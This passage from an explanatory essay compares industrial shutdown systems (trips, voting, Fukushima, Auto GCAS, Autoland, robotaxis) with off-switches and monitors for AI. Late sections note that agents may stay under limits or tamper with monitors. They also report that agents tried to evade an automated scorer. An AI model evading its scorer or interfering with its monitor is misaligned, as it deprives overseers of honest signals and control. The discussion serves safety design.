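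The shorter of CNAS's periods has already passed, counting from January 2024. In April 2026 Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype, and multi-party approval as speculative. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, reports that an early prototype of the guarantee hardware was successfully demonstrated in November 2024, but this falls far short of a commercially available chip that a hostile owner can't unlock. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise give restrictions built into chips their lowest readiness rating. They see no technical obstacle to restricting chips at the data-centre level, which requires knowing where the chips are and having access to the building.

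### Whoever holds the key

Thousands of security blocks make a chip hard to unlock, but they may all accept licences signed with the same key. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie's remedies include backups in several places, a quorum of signatories, and different keys for different batches of chips. A design flaw in the blocks could also halt legitimate work. And because the random numbers must be sent outside the data centre, about 10 kilobytes at a time, the owner of an isolated one may worry that other data could leave with them.

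NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects built-in kill switches as "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It notes that hospitals and air-traffic radar use the company's processors, and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips that nobody else can switch off. Part of its case concerns secret controls, whereas CNAS and Petrie propose open ones, and CNAS would apply them mainly to data-centre chips. The objection to a single point of failure still applies to any scheme with one key and one authoriser.

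An attacker might also be an AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how to keep a misaligned AI from using an off-switch system to shut down other AI activities.

The same key would give its holder power over other countries. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over alleged security risks in its AI chips. Nvidia insisted that there was no kill switch. American politicians are cautious too. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporter's guide to a bill on tracking exported chips, notes that the bill's text explicitly says it does not require a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that officials would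 still have to assess whether one is needed.

Ansari expects many states to refuse chips that a foreign authority could disable. Sharing that authority among several governments would make the chips easier to accept, but he notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Much would depend on the voting rule. If every government had to sign each renewal, any one of them could shut the chips down by not replying.

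## Shutdown systems that work without the operator

Dead-man's switches and expiring permissions stop a machine when an expected signal doesn't arrive, whether or not anything dangerous is happening. An independent shutdown system stops it when sensors detect a dangerous condition, so the system can act even if the operator is asleep and the normal controller has failed.

For example, a vessel might receive gas from a high-pressure pipeline. The normal controller reads the pressure and adjusts an inlet valve to keep it near 40 bar, and the vessel can withstand 60 bar. The shutdown system has its own pressure sensor and logic unit. If the sensor's reading reaches 50 bar, the logic unit cuts the current to a small solenoid valve, which releases the compressed air holding a second inlet valve open. A spring then pushes the second valve shut.

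The shutdown system has its own valve and sensor, even though the controller already has one of each, because a faulty controller is one of the most likely causes of high pressure. If both systems shared a sensor and it stuck at 35 bar, the controller would keep raising the pressure and the shutdown logic would do nothing, like the alarms that relied on the stuck gauge at Buncefield. If they shared a valve and the pressure rose because it had jammed open, the shutdown system could not close it.

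The Competent Authority concluded from both that fire and an earlier inquiry into the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on operators responding to alarms.

### Cutting the power to stop

The valve on the gas vessel needs electricity and compressed air to stay open, but it can close without either. A blown fuse, a severed cable or a leaking air hose therefore stops the flow. Engineers call this arrangement "de-energise to trip". It turns many faults in the shutdown system into unnecessary stops, which are expensive but obvious. The opposite arrangement makes sense where a false trip does serious damage, as when a sprinkler system soaks electrical equipment, but it requires backup power and a way to detect broken wires.

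A hard-wired emergency stop button uses the same principle. A small current flows through the button's closed contacts and keeps a contactor closed. The contactor is the heavy switch that feeds the motor. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, which stops the current and opens the contactor. The button stays down until somebody releases it. Designers often put two contactors in series so that the motor still stops if one has welded shut. The button doesn't depend on software, but a person still has to notice the danger and press it. It also has to be connected, which the "stop" button on the Buncefield screen was not. That control room had an emergency shutdown button for one of the three pipelines, but not for the one filling Tank 912.

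A reactor trip, the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, also cuts a holding current, but instruments can trigger it. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* describes a common American design. Four sensors measure the pressure in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the cooling water from boiling. Each sensor has a switch that flips at a set pressure and signals two separate sets of logic, known as trains. If at least two of the four switches flip, each train opens its own circuit breaker. Opening either breaker cuts the current to the rod drives, and the 40 to 60 clusters of control rods fall into the core.

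Each breaker has two coils. One needs current to keep the breaker closed, so losing power opens it. The other, the shunt coil, needs current to force it open. The shunt coil departs from the de-energise principle, but it provides another way to move a mechanism that sticks when the current is cut. Idaho National Laboratory's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary* (1998), a study of another manufacturer's reactors, reports that dirt, wear and lack of lubrication had affected such breakers in the early 1980s. Automatic use of the shunt coil and better maintenance improved their performance.

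### How often a trip fails

A shutdown valve may sit open for years, and if it seizes in that position, nothing visible changes. This is a dangerous undetected failure, which stays hidden until somebody tests the valve or the plant needs it. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system does not work at the moment it is needed, and its average is approximately

**λ × τ / 2**

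where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ is the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance of a hidden failure is zero. It grows by about λ every hour and reaches λτ just before the next test, so the average is half of that. NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also derives the formula by integrating an exponential failure curve. The approximation holds while λτ is small.

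Suppose the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, or about one every 57 years. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability of failure is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00876, so the system would miss about one demand in 114. With a test every five years, the average is 0.044, or about one demand in 23. The exact calculation gives 0.043, so the approximation slightly overstates the risk.

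The remaining risk depends on how often the plant needs the trip. If the pressure gets out of control once every ten years, the system tested yearly fails to stop it about once in 1,100 years, and the system tested every five years fails about once in 230 years.

*Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) stresses that the failure rate has to cover everything from the sensor to the valve. If the valve accounts for 60 per cent of failures, the sensor for 35 and the logic for 5 (invented figures), a second sensor reduces missed trips by less than a third, because the system still relies on a single valve.

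### Two channels with one weakness

Designers can make a failed trip much less likely by duplicating the whole path and letting either channel stop the process. A trip then fails only if both channels have failed. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is (λt)², where t is the time since the last test, and the average over the test interval τ is (λτ)²/3. With yearly tests the average is 0.0001, roughly 85 times lower than for a single channel.

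Unfortunately, the channels may share a weakness. A technician may calibrate both sensors with the same faulty instrument, or the same dirty gas may clog both valves. These are common-cause failures, in which one fault or event disables several supposedly separate protections together. The usual model assumes that a fixed share of all failures, β, disables both channels at once. The average probability of failure on demand becomes

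**βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3**

If β is 10 per cent, the common-cause part is 0.00088 and the independent part is 0.00008. The total is about 0.001, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from common-cause failures. Better components would reduce both parts, but extra copies of the same component would mostly reduce the much smaller independent part.

The share is also higher in practice than designers used to assume. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested a β of 12 per cent for shutdown valves, compared with 5 per cent in a 2013 industry handbook. Their values for the other equipment ranged from 11 to 20 per cent. The results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause events for certain equipment, so an average may fit a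 particular plant badly. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the values using more operating experience.

Reactors have more redundancy than most plants, and common causes account for an even larger share of their expected failures. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, based on records from 1984 to 1995, puts the average chance of a failed automatic trip at 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 45,000. Common-cause failures account for about 95 per cent of that. Nearly half of the total comes from two electronic cards, one in each train, failing together. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at a plant that was shut down. Staff found the failures before the plant returned to power, and the card's design later changed.

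If an operator can also trip the reactor by hand, the estimate falls by about 75 per cent, mainly because the manual signal bypasses those cards. The operator can therefore reduce the risk without being more reliable than the electronics. In the Babcock & Wilcox study, which assumed that the operator would fail one time in a hundred, a manual trip removed 99 per cent of the risk in one design but only 48 per cent in the other. The second design had a significant risk of failure in the rods themselves, and a manual trip probably can't do much if the rods won't drop.

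The better of those designs has an estimated failure probability of 8.7 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 115 million, when the manual trip is included. Fifteen years of records are too short to measure a probability that low. The figure comes from multiplying other estimates together, and Hauge and colleagues warn that such analyses can produce extremely good but unrealistic figures.

### Two out of three

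If either of two channels can stop the plant, a false signal from one is enough to shut it down. Requiring both to signal a trip prevents most false trips, but then a single dead channel blocks a necessary shutdown. The usual compromise is two-out-of-three voting, in which one faulty channel can neither stop the plant alone nor keep the other two from stopping it.

The table uses the same failure rate, yearly tests and 10 per cent common-cause share as the example. The other assumptions, chosen for illustration, are that each channel produces a false trip signal once in ten years, that a tenth of these signals have a common cause, and that technicians repair a faulty channel within a day.

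| Arrangement | Demands missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 114 | 1 in 10 years |
| Two channels, either can trip | 1 in 1,040 | 1 in 5 years |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1 in 60 | 1 in 100 years |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 1 in 890 | 1 in 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting misses slightly more demands than a pair in which either channel can trip, because it has three pairs of channels whose joint failure would disable it, instead of one. But it cuts false trips by about 95 per cent. False trips are a safety problem as well as an expense, because restarting a plant carries risks and staff who distrust a trip are more likely to bypass it.

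The table may understate how often the three-channel system misses a demand. It counts only common causes that disable all three channels, but a fault that disables two is enough to prevent a shutdown. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* doubles the common-cause part for two-out-of-three voting to account for this, which here brings the missed demands to about 1 in 500.

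Repairs change the voting too. If a technician takes one of the three channels out of service and leaves the voting rule unchanged, both remaining channels must agree to trip the system, so protection is weaker. If the technician changes the rule so that either channel can trip it, protection is stronger than before the repair, but false trips are more likely until the repair is finished.

### Safety integrity levels

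IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. IEC 61511 applies the same scheme to process plants. For systems that rarely have to act, each level covers a tenfold range of probabilities.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Where the examples fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | One channel, tested every five years (0.044) |
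| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | One channel, tested yearly (0.009); two out of three, tested yearly (0.0011) |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Two channels, either can trip, tested yearly (0.00096) |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | None |

A plant's designers estimate how often the dangerous condition will arise and how often they can tolerate the accident. The ratio between the two gives the level of risk reduction they need. The first recommendation in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) was a systematic assessment of this kind. Besides a calculated probability, the standards set requirements for redundancy and for avoiding design mistakes.

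The boundaries between levels are more precise than the data used to assign them. With the handbook's β of 5 per cent, the pair of channels has a probability of 0.0005, which is well within level 3. With the 12 per cent that Hauge and colleagues suggested for valves, the probability is 0.0011, which puts the pair in level 2, although the equipment is the same.

### How the protection disappears

These calculations assume that somebody performs the tests and that the tests find the faults. Skipping one yearly test doubles the average over those two years to 0.0175, which moves the single-channel system from level 2 to level 1. An incomplete test has a similar effect. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), a guide to these calculations, treats faults that a test can't reveal as a separate "residual" category. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the failures and they stay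 hidden until the equipment is replaced after ten years, the average rises to 0.0166, and more than half of that comes from the missed tenth.

Some faults are not caused by wear, and no routine test can find them. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector in the wrong place, which may pass every test and still not respond to a fire.

Testing is indispensable. In the Babcock & Wilcox study, tests and routine plant tours were the main way of finding component failures, and no failure was discovered through a real demand for a trip. Testing each of two channels yearly but six months apart, rather than both together, reduces the risk from independent failures by 38 per cent, according to NTNU. Staggering probably helps more if technicians who find one channel dead immediately check the other, because a common cause can then stay hidden for at most six months instead of a year.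 Technicians are also less likely to make the same mistake on both channels when they test them months apart.

At Buncefield, testing the independent switch on Tank 912 could leave it disabled. The switch had a check lever with three positions. A technician raised the lever to imitate the tank's floating lid reaching the limit, which triggered the alarm circuit, and then had to return the lever to the horizontal. The lowest position was for tanks that needed a low-level alarm, and on this tank it only disabled the switch. Without the padlock that should have held the lever, a technician could leave it low or it could drop, disabling the switch after it had passed its test. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the tank's original switch could not be checked at all, so the lever was probably meant as an improvement. The manufacturer later added a pin to block the lowest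 position.

Staff at the site had also knowingly run tanks without the protection. They knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept the tank in use until a new one arrived on 1 July. The very busy Tank 911 had no independent switch for at least nine months. A deliberate bypass has the same effect. For a single channel tested yearly, 77 hours of bypass in a year add as much risk as all the hidden failures, and twelve weeks add about 26 times as much.

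The Westinghouse reactor shutdown system is designed to work even while one of its main breakers is being tested. A bypass breaker, which closes only during these tests, carries current around that breaker, and the other main breaker can still drop the rods.

Neglecting the controller is unsafe even with an independent trip, because the trip is then needed more often. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months, a rate of about 50 times a year. If one in 50 of these failures had gone unnoticed until the tank was full, the switch would have been needed about once a year. A working switch that missed one demand in 114 would then have let the tank overflow about once a century, ten times as often as if it were needed once in ten years.

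### An attack on the shutdown system

Failure rates cover accidental failures, but an attacker can disable every channel at once. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the plant's office and control networks to its safety system. There they altered the firmware in the controllers' working memory, which gave them complete remote control, and they could have prevented an emergency shutdown. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

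The plant survived because of the attackers' mistakes. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators of that shutdown then found the malware. This is some evidence for building controllers that stop the process when they detect an internal fault, but a more careful attacker might have left nothing to detect. After the August attack, the same group broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

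More channels would have offered little protection if they ran the same vulnerable firmware. A shutdown system can also have its own sensors, logic and valves but share a network with the systems whose failures it guards against. The FBI mostly recommends separation: isolated networks for safety systems, one-way gateways for any data that must leave them, and locked cabinets for the controllers. It also recommends an alarm whenever someone leaves a controller's physical key switch in the "program" position, which permits reprogramming.

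### Choosing the limit in advance

A trip also needs a measurable quantity and a limit chosen in advance. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* lists 16 trip signals, including high pressure, low coolant flow and a rapid rise in neutrons, each with a stated purpose. If the water at the surface of the fuel boils too violently, a film of steam insulates the fuel and its temperature jumps. No instrument can directly measure some dangers, including how close the reactor is to that point, so designers infer it from temperature, pressure and neutron readings and set the trip to leave a margin. They can do this because the physics connecting the readings to the danger is well understood.

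Some dangers from AI systems are easy to measure. A bank can block an AI agent that spends more than a fixed sum in an hour, and a laboratory can cut off a sealed test environment at the first connection to the outside internet. Such limits could stop an agent without anyone understanding its reasons, as long as the agent can't change the measurement or the shutdown mechanism. They work best when the agent's task never requires crossing them. They are less useful for an agent that books travel, because it has to use the internet and spend money, and a fraudulent booking may look much like a real one.

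No accepted instrument can detect other dangers, such as a model deceiving its user or an instruction that looks harmless but is one step in an attack. Developers can use another AI model to give each session a danger score, but the score is a judgement and may be wrong often enough to make automatic stopping impractical. Suppose one session in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of those but also flags one harmless session in 1,000. In a million sessions, it would stop about ten dangerous ones and 1,000 harmless ones. Having three monitors vote would help only to the extent that their mistakes are independent, and three copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes.

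Even the people responsible may disagree about what counts as dangerous. According to Perez, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Plant engineers also disagree about where to set a pressure trip, but they can choose the setting before the pressure rises.

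A capable agent might also learn to stay below a limit while doing the harm another way, or to interfere with the monitor. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to evade the automated scorer that was grading them. Unlike gas in a pressure vessel, an agent may tamper with the sensor, so the designers of an AI trip have to plan for a threat more like the Triton malware than a stuck gauge.

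## Safe states and automatic takeover

A shutdown system can trip at the right moment and still cause an accident if the stop itself is dangerous. A scrapyard crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load when someone cuts the power. Leaving the power on keeps the load in the air, which does no immediate harm, but the crane can't be left that way overnight. It reaches a safe state only when the load is on the ground, and until then a person or an automatic system has to keep operating it.

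### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories, summarized in *Stop Categories*, part of a manual from the robot maker Universal Robots. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to an orderly halt, then removes it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

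Heavy parts keep moving under their own momentum after a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop uses the motor to brake them before cutting the power. If a saw blade takes 40 seconds to coast to rest and its motor can brake it in three (invented figures), the blade turns for 37 seconds longer after a category 0 stop. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users of one of its drives to keep everyone out of the machine's working area while it coasts. But a category 1 stop relies on the controls while braking, and Schneider Electric does not class the controlled braking on this drive as safety-relevant. If the braking fails, the blade should still lose power, slightly later than in a category 0 stop, and then coast.

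| Category | What happens to the power | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | A small drill that stops almost instantly | Heavy parts coast and suspended loads may fall |
| 1 | Stays on during the stop, then goes off | A saw, or a robot arm moving fast | The controls must work for a few more seconds |
| 2 | Stays on | A robot pausing while it grips a part | A fault could start the machine moving again |

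According to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, a motor manufacturer's guide, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 is presumably unsuitable because it leaves the machine with power to move.

Perez describes a "glide stop" on Washington's metro escalators that brought riders gently to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres) when staff halted an escalator for ordinary reasons. The emergency stop was immediate and could injure riders.

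### Shutting down a plant in order

A chemical plant needs a longer sequence, because an abrupt halt may release the heat and pressure inside. For example, a plant might feed a liquid steadily into a stirred vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat, while a pump sends cold water around the outside. An orderly shutdown could go as follows:

1. Close the feed valve.
2. Keep the stirrer and the cooling water running while the liquid already in the vessel finishes reacting.
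3. If the temperature rises anyway, add a chemical that stops the reaction.
4. Release the remaining pressure slowly to a flare, which burns off the gas.
5. Flush the vessel with nitrogen to remove flammable vapour.
6. Turn off the stirrer and the cooling water.

A single switch that cut all the power would do the first and last steps together. Suppose the vessel holds 5,000 kilograms, of which 500 have not yet reacted. If each unreacted kilogram gives off 1 megajoule, and warming the contents by one degree takes 10 megajoules, losing the cooling would let the temperature rise by 500 / 10 = 50 degrees. That could be enough to start a second, more violent reaction. When 100 kilograms are left to react, losing the cooling would raise the temperature by only 10 degrees.

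In a power cut, springs can close the feed valve and open the cooling valve. They can't keep the cooling pump running, so cooling needs either backup power or a tank of water high enough to drain by gravity. Relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if the shutdown sequence fails. A halted AI agent can also leave work in progress, such as scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

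### Heat that no switch can turn off

Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, were running when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. All three shut down automatically, and the control rods stopped the chain reaction within seconds. But the fuel kept producing heat, because it contained radioactive fragments of split atoms, and control rods can't stop those from decaying.

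The table applies typical shares of full power to Units 2 and 3, which each produced about 2,380 megawatts of heat at full power. These shares vary somewhat with how long the fuel has been in use. The last column shows how much water the resulting heat would boil away at normal atmospheric pressure.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
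| Immediately | About 6.5% | 155 MW | 250 tonnes |
| One hour | About 1.5% | 36 MW | 57 tonnes |
| One day | About 0.5% | 12 MW | 19 tonnes |

The earthquake had cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but diesel generators started and ran the cooling equipment. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical switchgear. Units 1 and 2 lost their batteries too. A steam-driven pump kept water flowing into Unit 2 for almost three days, but the fuel in all three reactors melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. The government did not declare the reactors in cold shutdown until December, nine months after they had tripped.

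Unit 1 also had a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam rose into pipes inside a tank of cold water, condensed, and ran back into the reactor by gravity. The system's valves were set to close if their controls lost power, because the designers treated a lost signal as a possible burst pipe. Japan's government investigation committee concluded that losing the batteries triggered this response and largely shut down the cooling. De-energising to trip made the gas vessel's inlet valve safer, but it works only if one position is safe in every emergency. Unit 1's valves had to be closed after a burst pipe and open after a power cut.

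The reactor trip at Fukushima worked, but it left the reactors safe only as long as somebody could keep cooling them, which falls well short of a safe state.

### An F-16 with an unconscious pilot

An aircraft cannot safely be switched off in flight either. If the pilot passes out, a machine has to fly until the pilot recovers or the aircraft is on the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this for a few seconds at a time. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

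*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes a system designed to keep a jet from crashing into the ground. Software predicts the jet's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash looks likely, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control at the last moment, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and then returns control to the pilot.

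One student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor called "Two recover" over the radio. The jet was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system rolled it upright and made it climb. Nobody on the ground or in another aircraft could have taken over in that time.

The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, which comes last even though it is the system's purpose. An earlier pull-up would leave more room above the ground, but it would also interrupt pilots who were deliberately flying low. A harder pull-up might save a few more aircraft, but the first requirement forbids any manoeuvre beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Following this ranking strictly means accepting some crashes that a more aggressive system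 could have prevented.

At first, pilots didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for American public servants, but the first save, weeks after installation, changed many minds. Tests that ended in 2010 had included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the statistical rule of three, that gives 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 pull-ups under similar conditions.

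Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary as saying it has saved at least that many. The Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so by that count it has already saved more lives than forecast. The count comes from the manufacturer, and each save involves a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, though that judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

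More air forces are installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reported that Taiwan would equip its whole F-16V fleet by the end of 2028. Lawmakers had pressed for faster work after a fatal crash in January. The air force thinks a computer failure could have caused that crash, in which case Auto GCAS might not have helped. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that American naval jets are also set to get the system.

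### Landing without a pilot

A pull-up gives an unconscious pilot time to wake, but some pilots never regain consciousness. In October 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not answer air traffic controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota. The aviation publication The Air Current reports that this accident inspired the aircraft electronics maker Garmin to develop Emergency Autoland for smaller aircraft.

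A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for long enough, or after a loss of cabin pressure. It first holds the wings level, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it selects an airport based on runway size, wind, rain and other factors. It then flies there, announcing its planned actions by radio. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. An aircraft on a runway with its engines off is in a safe state, though other traffic may have to wait.

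Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The system broadcast "pilot incapacitation" by radio, but both pilots had put on their oxygen masks and were conscious. The operator said they chose to leave Autoland on because of cloud, mountains, ice and the unexplained pressure loss, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

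Their choice matters because Garmin and the American regulator had assumed an incapacitated crew. Airliner systems for landing in fog need two or three copies of key equipment, but Garmin persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability by arguing that an aircraft without a pilot will probably crash anyway. Suppose an emergency system lands safely 99 times in 100. It would save nearly everyone whose only pilot had collapsed. But if a healthy crew would crash once in 10,000 emergencies, leaving the landing to the system would make a crash 100 times as likely, unless the crew noticed a failure in time to correct it.

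Monitoring the system would not have been easy. Autoland cannot abandon a bad approach and climb away for another attempt (a go-around), and the aircraft's manual supplement does not mention this limitation. A pilot who expected a go-around could lose seconds close to the ground. One of the King Air's pilots also said on the radio that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. To use another, they would apparently have had to cancel Autoland and lose all its help.

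Joe and Deanna Casey, flight instructors who are married to each other, disagreed about the case in *He Says, She Says*, an article in *King Air* magazine. Joe Casey denied that the landing was a true save, since the crew would probably have managed without Autoland, and he worried that praising it would teach pilots to press buttons instead of flying. He estimated that the 1,700 or so equipped aircraft had flown 250,000 hours without anyone pressing the Autoland button in an emergency. Deanna Casey thought the crew had made a correct decision, though not the only correct one, and said she probably would have taken over herself. Joe Casey seems right that the landing was not a true save. The flight is still good evidence that the whole sequence can work in bad weather, but a single success is very little evidence of how often it would fail.

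### A car that asks for its driver

An automated lane-keeping car usually has a conscious driver, so it can prompt the driver to take over before it stops. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on suitable roads. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021 and originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes.

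When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway, it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. It must keep driving while it waits. MarkLines, which hosts a copy of the regulation, notes that the car must also switch off any film or other entertainment on its built-in screens. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. The table assumes the shortest permitted wait and the hardest braking the car should normally use, 4 metres per second squared.

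| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered from 60 km/h | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Warns the driver and keeps driving | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds vibration | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and starts braking | 167 m | 361 m |
| 14 s or 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

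Experiments on takeover time can test whether ten seconds is enough for a driver who has been watching a film. The car may start the manoeuvre sooner if it has a severe fault.

The car can take longer to respond if the driver has passed out. It treats the driver as available if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise, it gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before requesting that the driver take over. In the slowest case, the car would start braking 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds after the driver lost consciousness. At 130 km/h it would have travelled about two kilometres by then, further than a German train at 160 km/h travels before the Sifa applies the brakes. This delay is tolerable only because the car can steer and avoid traffic in the meantime, which a train with a collapsed driver cannot do.

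A car stopped in a motorway lane with its hazard lights on is also in a poor safe state, because other drivers may run into it. Moving to the hard shoulder is better, but the automation must detect its surroundings well enough to change lanes, possibly just after a fault has made it less capable.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

A robotaxi has no driver who can take over, so it relies on its own software and on remote staff. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about six metres, at up to roughly 11 km/h, before stopping. She survived with serious injuries.

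Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over after a side impact usually makes sense because it gets a damaged car out of traffic, but with a person under the car, the safe state was to stay still. A human driver who felt the bump would probably have got out to look, but the robotaxi had only its sensor readings and the wrong classification. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded to collisions, and California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation.

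The obvious correction, having a car stay still whenever it is unsure, can cause problems too, as events in the same city showed just over two years later.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's customers and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, but that a car will occasionally request a "confirmation check" from staff before crossing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, which can prevent a car from reaching those staff.

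Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes until the company suspended the service. Mass Transit (2026) reported that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis and at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. Fortune (2025) put Waymo's fleet in the city at "hundreds", so SFCTA may have counted stoppages rather than separate cars in the larger figure. In comments to the state regulator, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cited three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response, though it said it could not determine the full extent of the problem from its records.

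When Waymo's robotaxis stalled after a power outage in San Francisco, each car's decision to stop and ask for help was reasonable. The safety engineer Philip Koopman explained in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that the problem was how many cars needed help at once. In a hypothetical fleet, 30 remote staff look after 500 cars, and each request takes a minute. On a normal day, a car drives for an hour between requests, and about eight cars are stopped at any moment. If traffic lights go dark and each car has to ask after every ten minutes of driving, the staff can keep only 30 × 10 = 300 cars moving. The other 200 are stopped, for nearly seven minutes at a time. Doubling the fleet without adding staff would leave 700 cars stopped, for 23 minutes at a time.

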